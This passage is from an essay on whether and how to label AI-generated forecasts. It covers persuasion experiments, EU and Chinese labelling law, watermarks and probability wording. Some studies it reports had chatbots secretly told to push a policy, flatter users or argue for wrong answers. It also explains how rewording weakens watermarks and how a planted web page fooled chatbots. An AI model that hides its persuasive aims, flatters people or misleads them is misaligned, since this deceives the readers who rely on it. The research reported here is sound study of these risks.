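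The reaction surprised van Geelen. He told Bloomberg, in comments relayed by Fahrutdinov in *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, that he thought the memo had set off worries investors already had, and that he would not have made it free had he expected shares to react. His firm held no bets against DoorDash, American Express or the software company ServiceNow, all of which the memo names. According to a summary of the Odd Lots interview, he also regretted naming individual companies. The scenario would have lost little without the names, since its argument concerns whole industries, but charging for the memo would have kept the warning from most of the people whose jobs and mortgages it describes.

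## Experiments on what readers do with AI forecasts and AI labels

To measure what difference a label makes, researchers give the same text to randomly chosen groups, add a label for some of them, and compare what people believe afterwards. Nobody can make that comparison for the Monday after the Citrini memo, because the memo went out only with its disclaimer.

A label might show readers that an AI wrote a text, make them believe it less, or help them tell a good forecast from a bad one. One effect can occur without the others. A reader may know that an AI wrote a forecast and believe it anyway, or may distrust all AI forecasts, including the accurate ones. Most label experiments have measured only whether readers know that an AI wrote a text and how much they believe it. They have also used news and political messages, so their results apply to forecasts only by analogy.

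### Whether readers learn where a text came from

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that the author was an expert AI model and another that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Of the people with the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Without a label, only 31% thought that AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had and the others were unsure. The AI label therefore gave many readers information they lacked. But 89.3% of the people with the false "human" label believed it too, so readers can rely on a label only if whoever attaches it is honest.

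A label adds much less to a conversation with a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, at least 98% knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. In the group without a label, 29.5% mistakenly remembered seeing a label. An importer who asks a chatbot about the strike already knows that the answer comes from an AI, but a colleague who receives the April article by email may not know that an AI wrote it.

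Readers can also misunderstand the label. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, after giving some of them one of several explanations of "AI-generated". The label had no significant effect on people told that AI had only polished a journalist's article or drafted it from a journalist's sources. It lowered the ratings given by people told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and had about the same effect on people given no explanation. Readers therefore seem to assume that AI did all the work. That would be wrong for a forecast where an analyst chose the question, checked the sources and corrected the model's figure.

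### How much a label lowers belief

In an earlier experiment, Altay and Gilardi showed about 2,000 Americans 16 headlines each, half of them true. Each headline had one version written by a person and one by ChatGPT, and participants saw only one of the two. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate. Adding an AI label roughly cancelled this advantage.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave a representative sample of British people an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Half of them saw a notice at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels on social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. The table gives their result in standard deviations,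 a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Experiment | What people saw | People | Effect of an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | News headlines | about 2,000 | Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share 2.7 points lower out of 100 |
| Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt | Policy article | 3,861 | Perceived accuracy lower by 4.1% of the scale, support for the policy unchanged |
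| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | Misleading images | 3,223 | Belief 0.14 standard deviations lower, willingness to share unchanged |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy message | 1,601 | No significant change in support or perceived accuracy |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chat about a policy | 1,500 | No meaningful change in support |

All these effects are small or absent. For comparison, Altay and Gilardi found that a "False" label lowered headline ratings by 9.3 points, more than three times as much as the AI label.

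The experiments that found no effect from AI labels were large enough to detect a big effect. GPT-4o's messages raised support for a policy by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that the AI label reduced that gain by more than about 1.7 points. However, the label called the AI an expert, which may have made the messages more convincing. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chats, support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with one.

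The effect on perceived accuracy may also be fading. When Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt ran their experiment in mid-2024, about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Among participants who read a short introduction to the technology before the article, the label's effect was weaker by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about the size of the average effect.

Nobody has shown that effects of this size carry over to forecasts. If they did, a reader who would otherwise consider the April article's story 60% likely might consider it 56% or 57% likely, still far above its real chance of about 3%.

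### Labels that reveal the instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed their chatbot to argue for a policy and to hide that aim. A third group saw the AI label together with these instructions. Their support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The notice revealed the aim, the method and the order to hide the aim together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

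A similar notice could suit model-written scenarios, since readers rarely see the prompts behind them. If readers knew what the models were instructed to write, they would have less reason to take the harm in Mary's story, or the confident tone of Time-R1's news, as a sign that the events were likely.

More informative warnings don't always work, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that flattered them. A plain AI notice made no measurable difference. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had little effect on whether its advice swayed them. Perhaps this is because users given a general warning still had to work out which parts of the advice to doubt, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants knew which position the chatbot would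 push.

### Whether a label helps readers tell good from bad

Lower belief is an improvement only if it affects the right texts. Psychologists measure this as discernment, the gap between people's average belief in true claims and in false ones:

$$D = \bar{b}_{\text{true}} - \bar{b}_{\text{false}}$$

Altay and Gilardi's participants rated true headlines higher than false ones, and the AI label lowered both ratings by similar amounts. This makes sense, because ChatGPT had written headlines for both true and false stories, so its involvement didn't indicate whether a headline was true. Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading posts, so their experiments can't show whether labels would also have made people doubt true ones.

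In a study of 433 readers of science posts, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct information seem less credible and false information seem more credible.

Doubting all AI forecasts equally could still help if most erred in the same direction. The models Spiro tested tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", so readers who subtracted a few points from each forecast would usually have come closer to the truth. They still wouldn't have known which of two forecasts to trust.

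Labels can also change how much people believe items that don't carry them. When only some items have a warning that they are disputed, people find the others more credible, according to a review of earlier work in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar experiment with AI labels on images. The labels made people less likely to believe claims next to AI-generated images, whether true or false, and more likely to believe false claims next to images made by humans.

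Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect of labels on unlabelled headlines. However, their second experiment could have missed a rise of up to 0.11 points on a six-point scale, as large as the label's effect on the headlines that carried it. If labels on AI forecasts work the same way, a pundit's unlabelled forecast might gain some credibility even if the pundit has a worse record than the model.

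Labelling only some forecasts may also spread suspicion, because readers could then believe they are seeing a mixture of human and AI work. The review of earlier work also covers an experiment in which people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only if readers believed that some of the profiles were written by humans and others by AI.

Labelling may put honest publishers at a disadvantage. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether or not people already suspected it. A newsletter that labels its AI forecasts could therefore lose readers to one that uses the same model without disclosing it.

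### What people do with a model's forecast

Several experiments have tested how people use a model's advice, some of them with real forecasts. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people six questions with numerical answers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Two groups could consult GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. One group's assistant was told to follow the methods of superforecasters, and the other's was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

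The table shows the average errors, in units that make the six questions comparable (lower is better):

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Instructed to forecast well | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Instructed to forecast badly | 0.64 | 0.47 |

When the researchers asked the poor assistant about the migrants directly, its answer was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the good assistant. Yet people who used the poor assistant did better than the control group, and over all six questions they did about as well as those with the good assistant.

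One question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, explains part of this. Some people seem to have confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin. The right answer was enormous, so the poor assistant's habit of guessing high helped its users. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. But Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out after seeing the results, so the difference between the assistants needs confirmation.

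It isn't clear why a poor assistant would help. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder, but the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that the trial doesn't isolate the cause. Every group also had some kind of AI, so the trial can't show whether either assistant is better than working alone. An origin label wouldn't have helped anyone choose between the two assistants, because both would have had the same one.

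In one experiment, an AI model arguing for wrong answers misled people more often than human persuaders did. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz that included at least three forecasts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People chose its answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, the figures were 85% and 35%. People were misled even though the researchers had warned everyone that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. The figures combine the forecasts with trivia and other questions, so results for forecasts alone might differ.

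People resist wrong advice much better when they can see whether earlier advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that was always right. When they didn't see the correct answers, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

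Readers of forecasts get this feedback only once the outcome is known, often long after they have had to decide. A label showing how the system's earlier forecasts turned out might replace some of the missing feedback, though Jones and colleagues didn't test one.

Without feedback, people may judge a prediction by things unrelated to its accuracy. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would behave as investors, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. Participants rated favourable predictions from the AI about 5.1 out of 7 for validity, those from the personality test about the same, and those from astrology 0.7 points lower. They rated unfavourable predictions 1.2 points lower than favourable ones, a bigger difference than the one between AI and astrology.

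People who found the astrological predictions more believable also tended to find the AI predictions more believable. This may partly reflect a tendency to rate everything high or low, since the same people rated all three sources. The predictions were also about the participants themselves, and readers may be more critical of a forecast about something else, such as a port.

### Win probabilities, vote shares and ranges

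The format of a forecast can change how people understand it. Before the 2016 American presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, according to Good Authority, and many people were shocked when she lost. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) ran experiments on two common formats, a candidate's chance of winning and the candidate's expected share of the vote. They found that seeing the chance of winning made people more certain of the outcome, confused many of them and reduced turnout. Forecasts of the chance of winning can also give the impression that the leading candidate will win more decisively, according to Pew Research Center.

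A small lead can produce a large probability. Suppose a candidate in a two-way race is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of getting more than half the vote is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{52-50}{2}\right) = \Phi(1) \approx 0.84$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The figures 52% and 84% describe the same close race, but a reader who mistakes 84% for a share of the vote will expect a landslide. A 60% chance of a strike could similarly sound like a forecast of a serious strike, although it contains no information about how long the strike would last.

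*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words instead of as a numerical range. The experiments used numbers about existing facts, such as migration figures, not forecasts.

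Weather forecasts provide closer evidence. In Joslyn and LeClerc's *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), participants played managers who had to decide whether to pay for salting roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Those given numerical uncertainty estimates made better decisions than those given only a forecast temperature, and trusted the forecast more. The importer deciding whether to pay for a backup route faces the same kind of choice. But the benefit depends on how well calibrated the estimates are, and good calibration is harder to ensure for a model's forecast of a strike than for a forecast of frost.

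### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested labels on AI forecasts. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) comes close, with an experiment on how people use recommendations from an AI whose workings they can't see. Participants received advice in words, and the paper leaves calibrated probabilities and ranges for later studies. The paper suggests that people may not know how much weight such advice deserves.

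An example shows why they would need to know the system's record. Suppose the dockworkers strike in 30% of contract years, and a model warns of a strike. The correct way to revise the 30% is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{strike})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{no strike})}$$

If the model warns in 80% of the years with a strike and 40% of the years without one, a warning doubles the odds of a strike from 3:7 to 6:7, which is a 46% chance. If it still warns in 80% of the years with a strike but only 10% of the years without one, a warning raises the odds eightfold, to a 77% chance. Readers would see the same warning and the same origin label in both cases.

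A suitable experiment could use about 100 questions that will resolve within two months, on subjects such as strikes, court rulings and economic data. Two AI systems would forecast each one, a strong system and a weak one, both with a measured record on earlier questions. A model would also write a short news article for each question, dated after the event. Each participant would see 12 questions, half with a forecast and half with an article, and would be randomly assigned to one of four groups:

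| Group | What the label contains |
|---|---|
| No label | Nothing |
| Origin | A notice that AI produced the text |
| Uncertainty | The chance of the event, the system's past accuracy compared with the base rate, and any assumption in the prompt |
| Both | The origin notice and the uncertainty information |

Participants would give their own probability before and after reading. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game with this sequence, in which people play city managers and revise a forecast after receiving advice. If a reader starts at $r_1$, sees a forecast $a$ and ends at $r_2$, the weight given to the forecast is

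$$w = \frac{r_2 - r_1}{a - r_1}$$

A reader who moves from 30% to 45% after seeing a forecast of 60% has given that forecast a weight of 0.5. Tiwari and colleagues calculated the same kind of weight for combining a model's forecast with an existing one, so the researchers could compare the weights people use with the ones that would have worked best.

The main outcome would be the Brier score of the participants' final probabilities, and paying them according to that score would encourage honest answers. An uncertainty label would succeed if its readers scored better than readers without a label and gave more weight to the strong system and less to the weak one. An origin label would have to meet the same standard. If it lowered the weight on both systems from 0.5 to 0.4, readers would be more sceptical but no better at choosing between them.

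Readers could improve their scores just by copying the probability from the uncertainty label. That would still be useful to them, but the experiment would then mainly test the model. Giving some participants the system's past accuracy instead of the probability would show whether they can use it to judge a forecast.

The experiment would need many people. Suppose that participants' average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, which is a guess, and that the researchers want to detect an improvement of 0.01. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group gives

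$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{0.06}{0.01}\right)^2 = 576$$

or about 2,300 people in all four groups. By Murphy's result, an improvement of 0.01 would be worth an average of about €1,000 per decision with €200,000 at stake. The large number of questions matters too, because with only six, a single misunderstanding like the one about bitcoin could decide the result.

The researchers should also ask all participants for their probabilities again a week later, and show some of them only a screenshot of the article with the label cropped out. A label that works only on the original page would not reach people who see a cropped screenshot.

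## Rules for labelling AI text and older rules for wording forecasts

Lawmakers in the EU and China required labels on AI-generated text without waiting for such an experiment. Their rules concern the origin of a text, while older American rules for listed companies and intelligence analysts deal with the uncertainty of a forecast, whoever or whatever produced it.

### What Article 50 requires

The EU's labelling rules are in Article 50 of its AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The article places duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations and people who use those systems for their work. For example, OpenAI is a provider, and a news site that publishes ChatGPT's output is a deployer.

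Providers must mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, in a form that software can read. They must also make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They don't have to if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

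The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. Matters of public interest include economic and financial developments, so news about a port strike would normally qualify. Reviewers must know the subject and examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system review the text isn't enough. If AI changes the substance after an editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. A site that lets a model update an approved strike forecast every hour would need a label from the first update.

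The disclosure duty doesn't cover many of the forecasts that people use for decisions. It doesn't apply to an answer that only the chatbot's user can see, a company's internal messages or, in the guidelines' example, a consultant's advice to a client. The importer could send the model's April article to every manager in the company without telling them a model wrote it.

### What applies in December 2026

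Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. The amendment gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market, but gave publishers no extra time. All the duties have applied since 2 December.

Texts published before 2 August need no label, so the rules don't apply to The Jerusalem Post's article about the four chatbots or the Citrini memo. If a model wrote a text before that date but it is published afterwards, the publisher needs to label it. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

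The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories to the part on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, the maker of Grok, isn't on the Commission's list, but the law also applies to companies that haven't signed. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that signing doesn't guarantee compliance and that much will depend on how the authorities interpret the rules.

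The code requires published text to carry a label with the letters "AI" where people notice it without clicking, for instance at the top or near the headline. Publishers may add "generated" or "modified", which made the label clearer to people in the Commission's user tests. According to the code, the disclosure is "not aimed at providing individuals with information about the trustworthiness of the content".

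The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a web page that introduces the rules, describes a more ambitious goal, which is to help people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". An origin label can do little towards that goal for forecasts, because strong and weak forecasting systems get the same "AI" label.

### A forecast, a newspaper article and a scenario

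If a news site publishes a model's forecast of a 60% chance of a dock strike and nobody at the site reads it first, the site has to label the forecast as AI-generated. The site can leave out the label if an editor who knows the port checks the substance and the publisher takes responsibility. Either way, the site doesn't have to tell readers how often the model's earlier forecasts were right. The editor's check is also more limited than it would be for ordinary news, because an editor can confirm what the union demanded in December but not whether it will strike in March.

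The Jerusalem Post's article would probably not need a label even if the newspaper published it today, although the law covers publishers outside the EU if they expect their AI text to reach readers there. The article quoted AI-generated answers from chatbots, but it was under the newspaper's editorial control. An editor could satisfy the rule by confirming that Grok had answered "28 February", but this would not make the date any more reliable. The newspaper said that the dates came from chatbots anyway.

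Article 50 doesn't apply to a scenario written without AI, no matter how many invented headlines it contains. If a model had produced the Citrini memo word for word, a firm that posted it today without review would have to label it, but a firm whose analysts had reviewed it properly would not. Investors would be reading the same story in all three cases, and none of the publishers would have to state its probability. The guidelines exempt AI-generated fantasy novels because these don't aim to inform the public, but a memo about the economy of 2028 could hardly rely on that exemption.

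In one of the guidelines' examples, a weather service that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media must label the warning unless somebody has reviewed it. An AI-generated safety warning needs no label once a public official has approved it. The duty to label doesn't depend on how likely the storm is to hit, which is mainly what a resident deciding whether to leave home would want to know.

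### China's rules

China's internet regulator and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures are broader than the EU's rules but also cover only the text's origin. Services that generate text must normally add a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, and must put a hidden label in the file. A user can ask for a version without the visible notice but then becomes responsible for labelling it. The service must keep a record for at least six months.

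In China, people who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden information and add their own notice, which distinguishes confirmed, possible and suspected AI content. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks. The Chinese rules also have no exception for text that an editor has reviewed, so the port forecast would need a notice even if an editor had approved it.

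### Why text loses its marks

The code of practice requires signatories to add digitally signed metadata (information about a file, stored alongside its contents) to formats such as PDF and Word documents. Plain text on a web page or in a chat can't carry metadata, so the European Commission relies on a watermark there, a hidden pattern in the words.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a well-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a simple version of the method, the software uses each token to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the model more likely to choose its next token from the green half. Readers notice nothing, but a program that knows the rule can count the green tokens. If a text has $T$ tokens and $G$ of them are green, the strength of the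 evidence is

$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

In text without a watermark, about half the tokens are green and $z$ is close to 0. Only about three in 100,000 such texts have a $z$ above 4, so a value above 4 is good evidence of a watermark.

Suppose the watermark raises the green share to 65%. A text of 200 tokens then has about 130 green ones, and $z$ is 4.2. At the same share, a text of 50 tokens has a $z$ of only 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach by chance. Thorough rewording that cuts the longer text's green share to 57.5% also lowers its $z$ to 2.1.

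The code therefore doesn't require a watermark in texts of fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The guidelines exempt very short outputs, such as single words or short sequences of numbers, from any marking. An answer such as "March" or "60%" needs no mark, although people are most likely to repeat these parts of a forecast. The April article would probably be long enough for a watermark, but an ordinary reader might be unable to check for it, because the code lets companies restrict the detection tool for plain text to verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers.

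The table shows what would probably happen to the marks if the April article started as a labelled PDF:

| What somebody does with the article | Visible label | Metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the file | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Pastes the text into an email | Lost unless copied too | Lost | Survives |
| Takes a screenshot | Lost if outside the picture | Lost | Survives in a long passage |
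| Translates or rewrites it | Depends on the writer | Lost | Weakened or lost |
| Repeats only "the car plant will stop in April" | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Forgers won't add a label. In 2022 the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed Doppelganger, a Russia-based campaign that had copied the websites of at least 17 media outlets, including *Bild* and *The Guardian*, to publish false articles. A language model makes such articles cheaper to write, and anyone who runs an open model can leave out the watermark.

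### When chatbots repeat an invented page

A claim's origin matters less once a chatbot has restated it in its own words. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking to people who asked, though Claude did not. Germain described the experiment in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI – and it only took 20 minutes*.

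A person wrote that page, so Article 50 would not have required a label on it. Labelling the chatbots' answers as AI-generated would have been correct, but it would not have alerted readers to the hoax. The trick was easy partly because nobody else had written about the subject, so the chatbots found nothing to contradict the page. Few people write about the dockworkers' contract at one port either, so someone who wanted to alarm importers could publish a page claiming that "analysts expect a strike in March" and wait for chatbots to find it.

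The same thing could happen by accident. If somebody posts the April article online without its label, a forecasting system may retrieve it as evidence that a strike is coming. An importer who then asks two chatbots may get the same answer twice because both used the same invented story. Machine-readable marks could help if search tools checked for them and set aside news reports dated in the future. The marks may be more useful for this than for informing readers, but this works only for pages that still have them.

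### Companies' forecasts and "meaningful" warnings

American companies used to fear that investors would sue them over any forecast that failed. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects listed companies from most such lawsuits if they identify a forecast as a forward-looking statement and add "meaningful cautionary statements" that name important factors that could make the actual result differ. Even without a warning, investors have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The protection doesn't cover forecasts in a company's first sale of shares to the public, and it doesn't stop the government from taking action.

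The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude boilerplate, standard wording that would fit any forecast. A federal appeals court applied it in *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004). Baxter, a maker of medical products, had published growth forecasts for 2002 along with a list of risks. When it reported disappointing results that July, its share price fell from $43 to $32. The court let the investors' lawsuit continue, partly because Baxter might have left out more important risks that it knew about, and because its warnings had stayed the same while its risks might have changed.

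Critics complain that the rule still produces boilerplate. Lawyers have good reason to list every conceivable risk and to keep wording that has already survived a lawsuit, so the lists grow long and hardly change from year to year. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared American companies' successive reports and found that companies that changed their wording substantially tended to have worse share returns afterwards. Changes to the risk section were especially informative. Investors were slow to react, perhaps because few people read a warning closely after seeing it many times.

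The typical notice under a chatbot's answers, "AI can make mistakes", has the same weakness, because it is true of every answer and so can't help anyone decide which ones to doubt. A useful warning on the strike forecast would list the things most likely to make it wrong, such as a government order to delay the walkout, and would change with the news. But even a good warning of this kind doesn't have to include a probability. The American law protects a company that forecasts revenue of $2.3 billion and gives ten risks without saying how likely it is to miss the figure.

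A 2016 EU regulation on investment recommendations requires more. Professional analysts must clearly label projections and price targets as such and state the main assumptions behind them. They must also list their recommendations on the same company from the previous 12 months. Readers can use the list to check how earlier recommendations turned out, although the analysts don't have to calculate a score.

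### What "likely" means to an intelligence analyst

American intelligence agencies tackled the wording of probabilities after a misunderstanding. In 1951 an official estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, meant a chance of about 65% and was surprised to learn that a reader had taken it to mean much less. He then asked his colleagues what they had meant when they agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

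Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for the agencies' analysis, now ties each expression to a range. The last column applies the scale to the importer's port:

| Expression | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | The April article's main events (3%) |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | A strike that starts in March (9%) |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | No strike this year (40%) |
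| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | A strike this year (60%) |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | |

The directive also requires analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty and to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgement. A forecast of 60% based on decades of contract talks deserves more confidence than the same figure based on one rumour. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could confuse "high confidence" with "high probability".

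Readers who don't see the ranges usually misjudge them. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people statements containing the directive's expressions and asked what probabilities they took them to mean. Without guidance, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. When the range followed the expression in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the figure rose to 66%. Putting the ranges in a table that opened with a click, or in a box that appeared when the mouse moved over the words, made no substantial difference.

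Even a reader who knows the scale loses information. The importer's backup route is worth buying if the chance of a delay is above 10%, but "very unlikely" covers chances on both sides of that threshold, so the importer can't decide from the phrase alone.

Words also make forecasts less accurate. If the true chance is $p$ and a forecaster reports $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

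If the chance of a strike really is 60%, replacing that figure with 67.5%, the middle of the range for "likely", worsens the expected score by $0.075^2 \approx 0.006$. That is more than Tiwari and colleagues gained by combining language models with statistical forecasts. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded more than 800,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into categories like "likely" and found a real loss of accuracy, which was largest for the best forecasters.

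### Should AI forecasts carry a label?

An origin label shows readers that a model wrote a text, which they often can't work out by reading it. A manager who learns that a model wrote the April article can ask what instructions the model had, or whether anyone checked the article. The manager might not think to ask if the article looks like a newspaper cutting.

A label could also make publishers more accountable. If a site can change "March" to "June" once March has passed without the predicted strike, it will never appear wrong. A label with the date, the publisher and the model version would let outsiders collect the site's forecasts and count the misses. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to the authorities about a missing label, but the Act's labelling rules don't entitle anyone to see a forecaster's track record.

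One objection is label fatigue, where "AI" labels may become so common as more writing involves AI that people stop noticing them. Some participants who wrote scenarios for Kieslich and colleagues predicted this. The exception for human review should reduce the number of labels, but it also means that readers can't assume unlabelled text was written without AI.

Labels can also give false reassurance. Readers may assume that an unlabelled forecast comes from an expert when an editor has merely approved a model's answer. An uncertainty label such as "60%" looks like a measurement even if a chatbot produced it in a few seconds without searching for news. Publishers could also game a published record by filling it with easy questions, retiring a model after a bad year, or running ten models and showing only the best performer. To prevent this, someone other than the publisher would have to keep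 the record and include every forecast.

The most serious objection to labelling AI forecasts is that human forecasts go unlabelled. A columnist who writes that the dockworkers "will surely strike" doesn't have to give a probability or mention past mistakes. The best AI systems now do about as well as top human forecasters in tournaments, so a warning on the AI forecast alone could push readers towards a worse human one. Experiments on news suggest that the AI notice would lower readers' trust only a little, but it would do so for good and bad systems alike.

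This is a good argument against relying on origin labels, but not against uncertainty labels, which could apply equally to people and models. The securities law and the intelligence directive already work that way, since a company or an analyst has the same duties whether or not a model helped with the forecast. It would be fairer to start with forecasts that publishers put in headlines or sell as guides to decisions, since a columnist might reasonably resist giving a probability for every passing remark.

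### A sample label

The labels below are for the importer's strike forecast and the model's news article dated 14 April. The port and the model's record are fictional.

| | Strike forecast | Article dated 14 April |
|---|---|---|
| **Type** | Forecast | Scenario: one way events could go, not news and not a prediction |
| **Origin** | AI model (name and version) with news up to 7 January; no human review | Same model, told to write as if on 14 April and to include a plant closure |
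| **Date made** | 8 January | 8 January |
| **Probability** | Strike this year 60% (starting in March 9%, in another month 51%); no strike 40% | About 3% for the main events together; lower with the details |
| **What would count as right** | Dockworkers stop work for at least 24 hours, starting by 31 December, according to the port authority; a lockout by employers doesn't count | No scoring rule |
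| **Past record** | 200 earlier contract disputes: Brier score 0.18, against 0.21 for always answering 30%, the past rate of strikes | None, because nobody scores the model's scenarios |

The forecast's label compares the model's Brier score with that of a constant forecast because few readers would know whether 0.18 is good. Here it is modestly better than the score from always forecasting the base rate. A fuller label could add calibration, for example that 22 of the 40 disputes to which the model gave about a 60% chance of a strike ended in one. That is 55%, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the model may be well calibrated or may overestimate the chance of a strike.

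The scenario's label includes part of the prompt so that readers don't mistake the car plant's closure for a forecast. If a publisher has no estimate for a scenario, it should write "not estimated" on the label rather than leave the line out.

The date matters because forecasts become outdated. By March, a forecast made on 8 January may not account for two months of negotiations. When a publisher updates the figure, it should keep the old one visible, with its date, so that readers can see how the forecast has changed and nobody can hide one that turned out wrong.

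Few people will read a table this long, and a screenshot may leave it out. The code of practice encourages publishers to put additional details in an interactive layer behind the AI icon, but Wintle and colleagues' results suggest that information behind a click hardly affects what people understand. The most important figures should be in the headline or the first sentence: "AI forecast, 8 January: 60% chance of a dock strike this year, 40% chance of none." The April article could open with "Scenario written by AI on 8 January" and repeat "in this scenario" beside every invented headline, so that a screenshot of one passage still contains the warning. This short version has no room for the model's record, so a reader who plans to spend money based on the 60% would still need the full label.
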